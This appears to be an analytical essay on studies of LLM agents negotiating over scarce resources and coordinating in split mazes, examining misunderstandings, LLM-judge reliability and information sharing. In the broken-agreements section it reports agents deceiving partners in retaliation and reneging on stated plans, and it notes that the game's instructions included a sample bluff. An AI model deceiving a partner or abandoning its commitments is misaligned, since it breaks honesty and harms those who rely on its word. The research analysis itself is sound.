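Scenario gen_012 in the paper's appendix shows how a real conflict of interest and a misunderstanding can arise over the same resource. The paper calls the resources r1, r2 and r3, but in the wood, stone and gold version, the projects are as follows.

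| | Agent A needs | A's points per run | Agent B needs | B's points per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| project_a | 3 stone | 9 | 3 gold | 1 |
| project_b | 3 stone, 2 gold | 4 | 3 stone, 1 wood | 9 |
| project_c | 2 gold, 1 wood | 1 | 2 stone | 4 |

If A had the stock to itself, it would buy nine stone for 13.50 and run its project_a three times, for 27 points. B would buy nine stone and three wood for 16.50 and run its project_b three times, also for 27 points. C is the sum of the two, 54. But together these plans need 18 stone, and only ten are available.

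Ten stone are enough for three runs of a 9-point project, whichever agent runs it. The agent that goes without stone can add two more points from the other resources. The total is then 29, which is the most the pair can earn, and M/C is 29/54, or about 0.54. The main ways to divide the stone give these results:

| Purchases | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 stone. B: 6 gold | 27 | 2 | 29 |
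| A: 6 stone. B: 3 stone, 1 wood | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| A: 5 stone. B: 5 stone, 1 wood | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| A: 3 stone. B: 6 stone, 2 wood | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| A: 4 gold, 2 wood. B: 9 stone, 3 wood | 2 | 27 | 29 |

This is a preference conflict. Even if both agents knew both project lists, they would still disagree, because A wants the first row and B wants the last. The equal split is the worst of the five. It leaves A with two units of stone it can't use, and the pair earns seven points less than it could.

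The table also shows why the optimum rate is a harsh measure when interests conflict. A pair that settles on 18 and 9 earns 27 of the 29 possible points, but the round counts as missing the optimum. The agents were told to maximize their own rewards, so an agent has little reason to accept 2 points for a slightly higher total. Over four rounds with the same projects, taking turns at 27 and 2 would give each agent 58 points, compared with 54 from taking turns at 18 and 9. But the agent that accepts 2 points first must trust the other to accept 2 in the next round. In the games with unchanged projects, only 2.2 per cent of pairs alternated through all four rounds.

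The following two invented exchanges add a misunderstanding to the same projects and prices. In the first, B is willing to let A have the stone this round and writes only, "I'll run project_a twice," meaning that it will buy six gold. A's own project_a needs three stone per run, so A thinks B will buy six stone. Believing that only four stone are left, A buys three and runs its project once. A earns 9 instead of 27 and B earns its 2, for a total of 11 instead of 29, and seven stone go unsold. This is a false conflict, because A has made room for a demand that B never made. The agents don't argue and the round goes through, so neither has an obvious reason to ask what went wrong.

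If B instead writes, "I'll run project_c twice," B means that it will buy four stone and earn 8 points. A's own project_c uses gold and wood, so A concludes that B won't buy any stone and buys nine. The two orders total 13 stone, and both agents score zero. If A had understood the message, it could have bought six stone and earned 18 points, for a combined score of 26.

The confusion can be harmless. Both agents' project_b takes three stone per run, so if B offers to run project_b once and A mistakes it for its own project_b, A still leaves the right amount of stone. In all three cases, B could have avoided the problem by writing what it would buy, such as "six gold", instead of the project's name.

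### The rubric for misaligned mental models

Yao and colleagues looked for such misunderstandings with an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels transcripts by a written rubric. The judge read the whole game, including the purchases and results, before labelling each round.

A round qualifies as "misaligned mental models" only if it meets three conditions. First, both agents must have made a concrete proposal, claim, correction or purchase. Second, their words or actions must reveal incompatible assumptions about the rules, the limits, the resources each needs, a project's requirements or which plans are possible. Third, the incompatibility must remain unresolved in that round. Nearly every round ends with two purchases, so the first condition excludes very few rounds, and the second accounts for most of the exclusions.

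The rubric also excludes three cases. If both agents understand the task the same way and want the same scarce resource, the round is an ordinary preference conflict. If they notice the mismatch and settle on a revised plan that both understand, the label is "misalignment recovery". If a purchase merely differs from what the agents had explicitly agreed, the label is "agreement abandonment". These distinctions are sensible and correspond closely to the difference between mismatched beliefs and conflicting preferences.

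A judge using a written rubric can only find what the agents reveal. In the first invented exchange, A's three stone and B's six gold are well within the supply. To spot the mistake, the judge would have to notice that A had bought less than it could use and work out why. Misunderstandings are much easier to see when the agents argue about them, so the label probably misses some that they don't argue about. It also leaves out rounds in which both agents hold the same false belief, since their assumptions are then compatible.

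### Broken agreements

Agents can share an accurate understanding of a plan and then fail to carry it out. The rubric's "agreement abandonment" label applies when an agent publicly states a specific intention and then buys something materially different without warning. It applies even if the other agent never accepted the plan, as long as the statement was definite enough to rely on. "I might take wood" is too vague, but "I'm likely staying away from gold" is definite enough.

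In one game, agent B proposed taking two stone and eight wood and leaving eight stone and two wood for A. A accepted and bought exactly that. In its scratchpad, B then worked out its purchase again from the beginning, without mentioning the deal. It noticed that ten wood would allow a second run of its best project, and bought ten. Together the agents had bought 12 wood, two more than the supply, so both scored zero. The researchers call this *proposer amnesia*.

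Another example uses the same projects as the scenario above. Qwen, playing A, offered to take six stone and some gold. Sonnet, playing B, confirmed the split, repeated that the stone came to exactly ten, and bought four stone and some wood. Qwen then worked out that three runs of its project_a would earn 27 points, announced that it was taking ten stone, and bought them. Sonnet's purchase was already final, so the pair had ordered 14 stone and got nothing. The agreed amounts of stone could have earned them 27 points together.

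This case is hard to classify. Both agents clearly understood the deal, so Qwen broke an agreement. But Qwen also told Sonnet to use "the remaining stone", although ten was the entire supply, and its scratchpad shows that it expected Sonnet to get some. At that point, Qwen was either reasoning from an impossible plan or not checking the plan at all. A strict reader of the rubric might also withhold the abandonment label because Qwen announced the change, even though it did so too late for Sonnet to respond.

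Other broken promises were deliberate. In a third game, agent A concluded that B had lied about its purchases in the previous round, writing "They lied to me!" in its scratchpad. It then hinted that it would buy one resource and bought another. The instructions may have encouraged such deception, since they included a sample scratchpad entry in which an agent decides to bluff. "Agreement abandonment" therefore covers forgetting, opportunism and retaliation, and Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing failed understanding from rational defection to future work. *When Plans Collide*, which describes a game of the same design, divides joint planning into learning about the partner, forming a plan and carrying it out, and places abandoned agreements in the last stage.

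### One name for two projects

The researchers' main example of misaligned mental models is a dispute over what project_c requires. Agent A writes, "According to my game rules, project_c requires stone×2." Agent B replies, "My project c needs gold×5, not stone." They never resolve it. Together they order 11 stone, one more than the supply, and the game cancels the round. In the judge's view, each agent had treated its own private model as authoritative.

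Both agents read their own project lists correctly. The figures they quote match a scenario in the appendix in which A's project_c needs two stone and earns 6 points, while B's needs five gold and one wood and earns 1 point. The false belief was that "project_c" meant the same project on both lists. B's reply could have cleared this up if A had taken the word "my" literally.

Every agent in the experiment had projects named project_a, project_b and project_c. The researchers kept the names abstract so they would not hint at what a project needed or was worth. Numbering A's projects one to three and B's four to six would have revealed just as little, and the agents could not have confused the two lists. The researchers told the agents in their instructions that the other party's projects were different, but not that both lists used the same names. In a simpler example of the same problem from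 Reid and colleagues, one agent asks another to "set the counter", and the other sets a different counter.

Two more of the paper's examples contain this confusion. In one, B suggests that A run project_b with two gold and three wood, which are the requirements of B's own project_b. A answers that its project_b needs one gold and six wood and suggests new quantities, B accepts, and the pair reaches the joint optimum. The judge labelled this round a recovery. In the other, B lists its three projects, and A objects that they do not match its "rule sheet" and asks which set of rules B is using. B's list is accurate, since it matches another scenario in the appendix item by item, so B's honest disclosure started a dispute it should have prevented.

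The researchers call their examples representative, but they give only one for each label, and three examples are too few to show that most of the labelled rounds are naming collisions. The confusion also may be avoidable. Under an earlier set of labels, the judge found a "specification dispute", meaning that the agents disagreed about what a project required, in 52.3 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's rounds that fell short of the optimum, but in only 10.3 per cent of Sonnet's. Both models had the same kind of instructions and the same duplicated names, so Sonnet seems to have kept the two lists apart much more often. The researchers had not checked these earlier labels against human judgement and advise reading them only as a rough guide.

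A naming collision is still a mismatch, because the agent has a false belief about what its partner needs, and the invented exchanges show that this can lose a pair most of its reward. But the experiment has no condition with distinct names, so it can't show how much of the measured mismatch comes from the names. That matters to anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere. If the names cause most of it, designers can fix the problem by giving every project a unique name, but if agents also misjudge each other's needs when every name is clear, they need better ways to check what they have understood.

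### How often the label appears, and how reliable it is

The judge found misaligned mental models in 21.4 per cent of all rounds. The table compares this with three other labels, and a round can have more than one. "Suboptimal" means a round that went through but earned less than the joint optimum. The last column, Cohen's kappa, measures how well the judge agreed with human labels.

| Label | All rounds | Optimal | Suboptimal | Overdrawn | Kappa |
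|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 21.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% | 0.53 |
| Agreement abandonment | 17.1% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% | 0.63 |
| Coordination withdrawal | 32.6% | 11.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% | 0.70 |
| Misalignment recovery | 23.8% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 0.9% | 0.30 |

"Coordination withdrawal" means that the agents disagreed and fell back on a safe split instead of working out the best plan. It is by far the most common label in suboptimal rounds. The mismatch label is almost as common in optimal rounds as in suboptimal ones, and is noticeably more common only in overdrawn rounds.

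Since about half of all rounds reached the joint optimum, the figures imply that roughly 260 of the 620 or so rounds labeled as mismatches also reached it. Fewer than 180 of the mismatch rounds ended in an overdraw. Some of those 260 pairs may have disagreed about a project that neither agent ended up running. Others may have been lucky, or the judge may have mislabeled their rounds.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its labels with human ones on 40 rounds from ten games. The simplest measure would be the share of rounds on which the two agree, but that can be misleading, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

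κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human marked 40 per cent of the rounds as mismatches and the judge marked 37.5 per cent. By chance, both would mark 0.4 × 0.375 = 15 per cent of the rounds and both would leave 0.6 × 0.625 = 37.5 per cent unmarked, so the expected chance agreement, P_e, is 52.5 per cent. A kappa of 0.53 therefore means they agreed on 31 of the 40 rounds, since (0.775 − 0.525) / 0.475 is 0.53.

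A kappa of 0.53 counts as "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, but as "weak" on a stricter scale given in a review of *Medical Diagnostic Tests*. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the Landis and Koch scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary. The review also points out that kappa assumes independent cases, but rounds from the same game are not independent.

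Only one breakdown of the 40 rounds fits the published percentages. The judge and the human agreed that 11 rounds were mismatches and that 20 were not, while the human alone labelled five as mismatches and the judge alone labelled four. The judge therefore found 11 of the 16 mismatches that the human identified, or 69 per cent, and gave a false alarm in four of the other 24 rounds, or 17 per cent. At that false-alarm rate, the judge would label 17 per cent of rounds as mismatches even if there were none, which is the same rate it reported for optimal rounds.

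*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such error rates to correct a judge's raw figures. If x is the true share of rounds with a mismatch, the judge's 21.4 per cent should consist of 69 per cent of x plus 17 per cent of the rest:

0.214 = 0.69x + 0.17(1 − x)

With unrounded error rates, x is about 9 per cent, less than half the raw figure. The same calculation for overdrawn rounds gives about 42 per cent, slightly more than the judge reported. So if the error rates hold everywhere, mismatches were rarer overall than in the raw figures but more concentrated in the rounds that failed.

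That is a big assumption, because twenty-four rounds are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 36 per cent. If it were 7 per cent, the corrected overall figure would be 23 per cent, but if it were above 21 per cent, false alarms alone could account for every mismatch the judge found. The judge's error rates may also differ between optimal and overdrawn rounds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, and the same caution applies here. The 40 rounds were also not typical, since the judge found mismatches in 37.5 per cent of them but in only 21.4 per cent of all rounds.

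The recovery label is less reliable. Its kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on 28 of the 40 rounds. The human labelled six rounds as recoveries and the judge labelled 16, but only five rounds were on both lists. A recovery requires one agent to make a correction and the other to take it up, and the judge seems to have assumed the second too readily. The true share of rounds with a recovery is therefore probably well below 23.8 per cent.

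These figures also come from three models that Yao and colleagues, who tested no flagship models, describe as small. A later benchmark of cooperative puzzles, *PARLEY* (2026), puts grounding failures at 17.4 per cent. In one puzzle, an agent submits "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learns that it is wrong and submits it again, while its partner describes the remaining differences only vaguely. The partners in these puzzles want the same result, so conflicting interests cannot explain the failures. People have similar trouble. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues studied chat logs in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system, and found that disruptions often came from differences in what the participants believed and assumed.

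### From the label to a cause

In the raw figures, about 28 per cent of rounds with the mismatch label ended in an overdraw, compared with about 12 per cent of rounds without it. We would expect this pattern if misunderstandings cause agents to order too much, but other causes could also produce it.

Scarcity may produce both. Across all pairings, 24.7 per cent of rounds at a ratio of 0.5 ended in an overdraw, compared with 6.9 per cent at a ratio of 1.0. If agents competing for the same stone also argue more about who needs what, the label will be common in overdrawn rounds even where the argument made no difference. The project_c round could be such a case. A needs stone for project_c, and B's highest-scoring use of stone is a project_a that takes two stone and one wood for 6 points. The two might have ordered too much stone even if they had understood each other perfectly.

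Hindsight could also have affected the labels, because the judge had the result of each round when labelling it. A reader who knows that two orders exceeded the supply may look for a misunderstanding and find one in remarks that would have seemed harmless in a successful round. The researchers could test this by giving the judge the same transcripts without the results.

Even if every label were correct, the label would not explain most overdraws, because 61 per cent of the overdrawn rounds did not have it. Many involved a broken agreement instead, and some had both labels or neither. In rounds with both, the labels don't show whether the agent broke its promise because it misunderstood the situation or for an unrelated reason.

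The label establishes only that in some rounds, agents made incompatible claims about the task and went on to buy without settling them. The transcripts show that this happened in games the same models could solve alone. Measuring how much it hurt their results requires the counterfactual test. Giving the projects distinct names would show how much of the trouble came from the names. Showing both agents both project lists would remove every honest mistake about what the other needs, and Yao and colleagues ran this second experiment with one of their pairs.

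## What happened when the negotiating agents were given the same information

Yao and colleagues put both agents' project lists into each agent's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The rules and the instruction to maximize one's own reward stayed the same, so this comes close to the counterfactual test for a mismatch.

Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini played 120 such games, or 480 rounds, across all three compatibility ratios. The table compares these games with the 120 in which the same two models each saw only their own list.

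| Measure | Own list only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds labelled "misaligned mental models" | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of best joint reward earned (efficiency) | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds labelled "agreement abandonment" | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Equal splits that missed the optimum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

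### What the disclosure removed

The judge had found a mismatch in about 180 of the 480 rounds, but it found mismatches in only about five when the agents could see both lists. If its false-alarm rate were 17 per cent, as estimated from a human check of 40 rounds, it would have labelled about 80 of the rounds played with both lists as mismatches. Either its false alarms are much rarer than that small sample suggested, or they arise mostly when agents discuss what their projects need, which they have less reason to do when they can read both lists. Under the earlier, unchecked set of labels, helpful clarifications fell from 18.9 to 4.2 per cent of optimal rounds.

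The experiment can't show how much of the mismatch came from the duplicated project names, because an agent with both lists learns what its partner needs and also sees that there are two projects called project_c.

Overdrawn rounds fell from 59 to 39. If the disclosure affected overdraws only by removing mismatches, 175 fewer mismatches prevented 20 overdraws, or about one overdraw for every nine mismatches removed. Most of the mismatches the judge had found would then not have made the pair lose a whole round. The drop of 20 is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and it is even less certain because rounds from the same game are not independent.

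Equal splits that missed the optimum almost disappeared. In scenario gen_012, for example, an agent with access to A's list can see that an equal split of the stone would leave two of A's five units unused.

### Smaller losses, but no more optimal plans

The pair earned more of the possible reward without reaching the joint optimum any more often. This can happen because a round that falls just short of the optimum adds almost as much to efficiency as an optimal round, but doesn't count towards the optimum rate. If efficiency is a simple average over rounds, the published figures imply that the number of completed rounds short of the optimum rose from 167 to 201, but that these rounds earned about 84 per cent of the best joint reward, up from 77.

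The number of optimal rounds fell from 254 to 240, which could easily be chance, but a true improvement of ten percentage points would be hard to reconcile with these figures. For this pair, false beliefs about requirements were not the main obstacle to the best plan. Similarly, in Hammond's experiments, two people's rules grew more alike while their answers came no closer.

Broken agreements barely changed either, going from about 71 rounds to 66. In the earlier labels, however, abandonment rose from 10.2 to 22.5 per cent of the rounds that missed the optimum. But the judge could propose only two labels per round when it produced them, so it may have chosen abandonment more often because another common label had disappeared. There is no sign in either set of labels that shared information made agents more reliable.

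The results also differ by how far the agents' interests conflicted.

| Compatibility ratio | Overdrawn rounds | Share of best joint reward | Rounds at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.9% → 11.3% | 74.0% → 81.3% | 31.9% → 27.5% |
| 0.8 | 13.8% → 8.1% | 77.4% → 84.1% | 57.5% → 58.1% |
| 1.0 | 6.3% → 5.0% | 87.4% → 90.6% | 69.4% → 64.4% |

In games where the projects stay the same, pairs given the same information were twice as likely to follow a round that fell short of the optimum with exactly the same purchases. Yao and colleagues call this stubborn anchoring. On their account, agents who start with full information agree on a plan early and don't reopen it.

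The effect of memory fits this account. When both lists were visible, pairs in which both agents remembered earlier rounds reached the optimum in 45.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 54.2 per cent for pairs in which one agent lost its memory after each round. The pairs with memory loss also overdrew about three times as often (12.1 per cent against 4.2). Remembering a plan that had worked seems to have helped the agents avoid overdrawing but discouraged them from looking for a better plan. The researchers advise caution about this interpretation because Qwen sometimes does worse with a lasting partner even without the disclosure.

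A less worrying explanation for the repetition is that the agents had less to gain from changing course, because the remaining misses were smaller. At a ratio of 0.5, two self-interested agents who settle on 18 and 9 points may have good reason to stay there, although the measure counts this as a failure. The sample is also small, with only 339 rounds of this kind across all six pairings in the main experiment, an average of fewer than 60 per pair.

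### Revealing the rewards

In a smaller variant, Yao and colleagues also showed each agent the other's rewards. This implies that the main version showed each agent what the other's projects needed but not their rewards, so neither could work out the joint optimum without asking. In gen_012, A would know that one of B's projects takes three gold and another takes three stone and one wood, but not that the second has nine times the reward.

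When agents could see the rewards, they reached the joint optimum in 64.6 per cent of rounds. The researchers take this to suggest that agents need to know each other's incentives as well as each other's needs. That is plausible, but the variant had only 12 games, so the figure represents 31 of 48 rounds. Even if all 48 were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent. A few extra games with compatible goals could also have produced much of the rise, because when Qwen and GPT-5 Mini saw only the requirements, they reached the optimum in 27.5 per cent of rounds at the lowest ratio and 64.4 per cent at the highest.

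A larger experiment suggests that the effect of revealing rewards depends on the model. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents trade two resources and told each agent to maximize its own gain. Both agents could see the stocks, but the researchers varied what each knew about its partner's values: nothing, which resource the partner preferred, or the exact value of a unit of each. They tested ten models, each against a copy of itself, in 90 markets per condition.

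Giving the agents exact values instead of only the partner's preference raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent. GPT-6 Sol could already find nearly all the good trades from the preference alone, and it used the exact values to bargain harder. In markets where the second agent had more scope to gain at the pair's expense, that agent made more than twice as many counteroffers that increased its own share but shrank the total. Its gains rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while its partner's fell by 22.5.

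The result reversed in more complicated markets. With ten resources, the exact values raised the gains of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. With two goods, an agent can find a good trade if it knows which one its partner prefers, but with ten it needs to know how strong those preferences are. The Stanford game has three resources and six projects whose ingredients have to fit together, so agents may well need the rewards to find the best plan. They may also use the rewards to work out how much they can make a partner give up.

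### Asking agents to share, and asking them to think

Yao and colleagues also tried to improve play through instructions alone. They tested two additions to the system prompt and had Qwen and Sonnet play 20 games with each, all at a ratio of about 0.5.

The first added instruction was to begin every round by sharing the names, requirements and rewards of one's own projects and asking for the partner's. Agents seldom did this unprompted. A keyword search of the main games found that an agent announced how much of something it would buy in 48.8 per cent of rounds but described its projects in only 15.5 per cent. With the instruction, overdraws fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds, and optimal rounds rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent.

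The second addition told the agents to "actively reason about the other party's goals" and the projects it might be trying to run, with a reminder at the start of each round's conversation. The share of optimal rounds fell to 16.3 per cent.

The researchers suggest that this prompt made the agents over-deliberate and distracted them from carrying out their own plans. They did not test this explanation, for example by checking whether the scratchpads grew longer, whether the agents' guesses about each other were right, or whether an equally long reminder about something else did the same harm. The drop in optimal rounds may also be noise, since 13 of the 80 rounds across twenty games were optimal, compared with the 16 or 17 expected at the earlier rate. The gain from sharing projects is also small, at six or seven rounds. The fall in overdraws, about nine rounds, is more reliable but still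 small enough to need repeating.

If the second prompt did do harm, the reason may instead be that it asked for conclusions without supplying any facts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues and asked each agent afterwards which issue mattered most to its partner. The agents were right 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The researchers then showed finished transcripts to an outside reader with payoffs of its own. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its own payoffs matched the partner's, and 51.6 per cent when they were opposed. Because the transcript was the same in both cases, the difference shows that the reader was partly attributing its own interests to the partner.

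The models' confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, averaging 0.537 and 0.520, so an agent can't tell which of its guesses to check. A prompt to think about the partner's projects could therefore lead an agent to form false beliefs about what it doesn't know, whereas a prompt to exchange project lists would give it the missing information. Li and colleagues did not test a prompt to exchange lists.

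How deeply each agent reasons about the other may also matter. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* that mismatched depths of reasoning can impair coordination by leading agents to think too little or too much about each other. For instance, one agent may consider only what its partner wants, while the other also considers what its partner thinks about it. Telling Qwen and Sonnet to think harder about their partner could create or widen such a mismatch, though nobody measured this in the Stanford games.

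The experiments tested both additions only where interests clash most. The second prompt could help when goals are compatible, because an agent that thinks about its partner's aims might discover that they don't conflict with its own.

### Facts from the system prompt and facts from a partner

An agent may give more weight to a project list in its system prompt than to the same list in a partner's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which system messages rank above user messages. According to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), instructions in the system prompt apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting instructions elsewhere. The Stanford game puts a partner's words in a user-level message, after the phrase "The other party said".

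This ranking applies to instructions, and extending it to facts is a conjecture. But it would explain the dispute over project_c, because an agent that trusts its system prompt more than a partner's message will conclude that the partner has misread the rules. When both lists are in the system prompt, the agent no longer has to choose between its system prompt's description of project_c and its partner's.

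A partner also has a motive to mislead, so a sceptical agent might discount even an honest list. Sharing a list uses up messages, and the partner may leave something out.

The outcomes don't show that the system prompt worked better than having the agents tell each other their projects. At a ratio of 0.5, overdraws fell by 11 percentage points when Qwen and Sonnet told each other their projects, and by less than 6 points when Qwen and GPT-5 Mini read both lists in the system prompt. Optimal rounds rose for Qwen and Sonnet and fell slightly for Qwen and GPT-5 Mini. These results aren't directly comparable because the pairs were different, and Qwen and Sonnet were also supposed to reveal the rewards. A fair comparison would give one pair identical lists both ways.

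### Self-interest and the limits of one pair

Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap lies in the interaction, where the agents must form a joint plan, commit to it and carry it out. They rule out a lack of ability because the models could solve the scenarios alone, and a lack of information because the agents had full transparency. But self-interest could also keep two capable, well-informed agents from reaching the joint optimum.

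Self-interest probably contributes to the failures at a ratio of 0.5, since even an agent that understands gen_012 perfectly has good reason to refuse the 2 points that the joint optimum may leave it. When Qwen and GPT-5 Mini could see both lists and kept their memory, they earned 89.0 per cent of the best joint reward at this ratio but reached the optimum in only 23.8 per cent of rounds. Two agents that regularly settled on 18 and 9 points would produce similar figures. Broken agreements may have the same cause, since an agent that knows exactly what its partner needs can still choose to take more than it promised.

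At a ratio of 1.0, each agent earns its own maximum at the joint optimum, yet more than a third of the rounds missed it. Self-interest explains these failures poorly. Scenario gen_002 shows what can go wrong. A can earn its maximum of 10 points with one gold and six wood, or with three gold and one wood. B can also earn its maximum of 10 with three gold and three stone, or with four gold and six wood. Both of A's plans fit B's first plan but clash with its second, because the pair would order either 12 wood when there are ten or seven gold when there are six. B loses nothing by choosing its first plan, but it has to notice that the choice matters to A. As Yao and colleagues claim, this is a problem of forming a plan together.

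Still, the solo test does not fully rule out lack of ability, because one success was enough to pass. If each agent missed its own best plan one time in five, both would find it in 64 per cent of rounds (0.8 × 0.8), the rate Qwen and GPT-5 Mini reached. Measuring how often each model fails alone would settle this. The lists also apparently left out the rewards, so an agent could not be sure which plan its partner would prefer.

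Human negotiators miss efficient deals for two main reasons, according to a review in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). They withhold information for fear of exploitation, and they find it hard to work out the best deal even when they have all the information.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Yao and colleagues chose Qwen and GPT-5 Mini partly because they considered them the weakest mixed pair at a ratio of 0.5, with an efficiency of 74.0 per cent, but Qwen and Sonnet scored lower in their results, at 63.8 per cent. Their better reason was that GPT-5 Mini got into the most disputes about requirements, so the pair should have gained a great deal from the disclosure if such disputes were the main obstacle. Sharing the lists would probably do less for a pair that includes Sonnet, which had few such disputes and, under the earlier labels, broke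 agreements about twice as often as the other two models.

Results for newer models also vary from pair to pair. When Erdogan and colleagues mixed models in their trading game, disclosing exact values raised the joint gains of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 by 10.8 to 23.8 percentage points. It lowered the joint gains of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 9.6 points when one side had more room to exploit the other.

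Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that proposed trades to maximize the total gain, with both agents having to agree. When the mediator knew the agents' exact values, it came close to the best possible result. On the same markets, agents who bargained directly did better when they knew only each other's preferences than when they knew exact values. This suggests that self-interest wastes some of the value of shared information, but the mediator also plans alone, which removes the coordination problem. Separating the effects of self-interest and coordination would require agents who share a single goal but still have to plan together.

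## Agents with one goal and half the facts each: the split-maze and split-task experiments

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied how two agents coordinate when they have no conflict of interest. The agents had to find their way through a maze together, and they succeeded or failed as a pair. Each agent had a map of the maze with about half of the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed every square.

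The mazes were six squares by six, walls filled 30 per cent of the squares, and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. The agents wrote to each other in ordinary language and had to agree on every move before it counted. A game ended after 50 messages or when one agent wrote "ACTI!", which was supposed to mean that they had reached the goal. Another language model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it against the real maze under many ways of numbering the squares, keeping the most favourable result. Pairs were therefore usually not penalised for using an unusual numbering, as long as they used it consistently.

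The main score measures progress. If the shortest route from start to goal has a steps, and the pair's last valid position is b steps from the goal, the score is

(a − b) / a

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Each model also attempted mazes alone, 100 times with the full map and 100 times with the two half-maps side by side. The second baseline matters more here because it gives the lone agent exactly the information that the pair has. If the lone agent succeeds where the pair fails, neither missing information nor the difficulty of merging the maps explains the pair's failure. This check is also stricter than the one in the Stanford resource game, where a single success was enough.

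### The collaboration gap

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. Half of them solved the mazes almost perfectly with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse when the same information came as two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves, a drop that Davidson and colleagues call the *collaboration gap*. The table gives results for some of these pairs.

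| Two copies of | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.38 | 5% |

On an eight-step route, the 0.39 for GPT-4.1 Mini amounts to about three steps. The gap was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. But smaller models did not always do worse, since Grok 3 Mini did far better than Grok 3.

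GPT-5 had almost no gap. Its few failures came from the checking program, which did not recognise coordinates written as "r1c2", and its performance fell only slightly when the mazes grew to ten squares by ten. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what the best current models can do in a small maze. It is better evidence that a model can be good at a task without being good at doing it with a partner.

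Some of the measured gap may also come from the set-up. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored the maze separately, and the program marked this as a failure even though the instructions did not clearly forbid it. The instructions also said the game was "timed for speed" and told the agents to hurry. Lone agents got the same warning, but it could have hurt pairs more because only pairs have to use messages to make themselves understood.

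### Row first or column first

The conference version of *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange between two copies of Grok 3 that shows how a pair can go wrong on its first move. Both agents number the squares from 1 and put the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5). Agent A writes the row first and agent B writes the column first, but neither mentions which order it is using.

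| Square | In the maze | A, row first | B, column first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open | (1, 2), visible and open | (2, 1), hidden |
| Below the start | Wall | (2, 1), hidden | (1, 2), visible and a wall |

A proposes moving right to (1, 2), which is correct. It also lists (2, 1) as open, although that square is hidden on its map. B sees a wall below the start, mislabels it (1, 2), and objects that moving right to (1, 2) is impossible. B suggests moving down to (2, 1) instead, trusting A's report that this square is open. A accepts that (1, 2) is a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine".

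The two agents have now rejected an open square and agreed to move into a wall. B has also mixed the two conventions, because in its own notation (2, 1) is to the right of the start, not below it. A lenient check could count (2, 1) as the open square on the right, although "down" refers to the wall.

A could have found the mistake, because both maps show the same maze and a square that is open on one cannot be a wall on the other. The contradiction meant that one agent had misread a map or that the two were naming squares differently. A instead reasoned that a wall on either map makes a square impassable, which is sensible for a square it can't see but not for one it can.

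The agents could not have found the problem by checking the start and the goal. Swapping rows and columns reflects the maze across its diagonal, and both (1, 1) and (5, 5) lie on that diagonal, so their coordinates are the same under either convention. Checking any landmark off the diagonal would have exposed the problem, as would a phrase such as "(1, 2), the square to the right of the start". As with the name project_c in the Stanford game, the agents used the same label for two different things, and most of what each said about its own map was accurate.

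Pairs sometimes resolve such contradictions. In another game, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a move, saying its map showed a wall at (2, 2). Grok 3 Mini replied that Gemini had earlier listed that square as open. Gemini rechecked its map, admitted it had misread it, and accepted the move. Grok 3 Mini had checked the objection against its partner's earlier message, whereas the Grok 3 agent had simply deferred. In a third game, GPT-4.1 shared its map correctly, but Gemini misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 accepted the correction.

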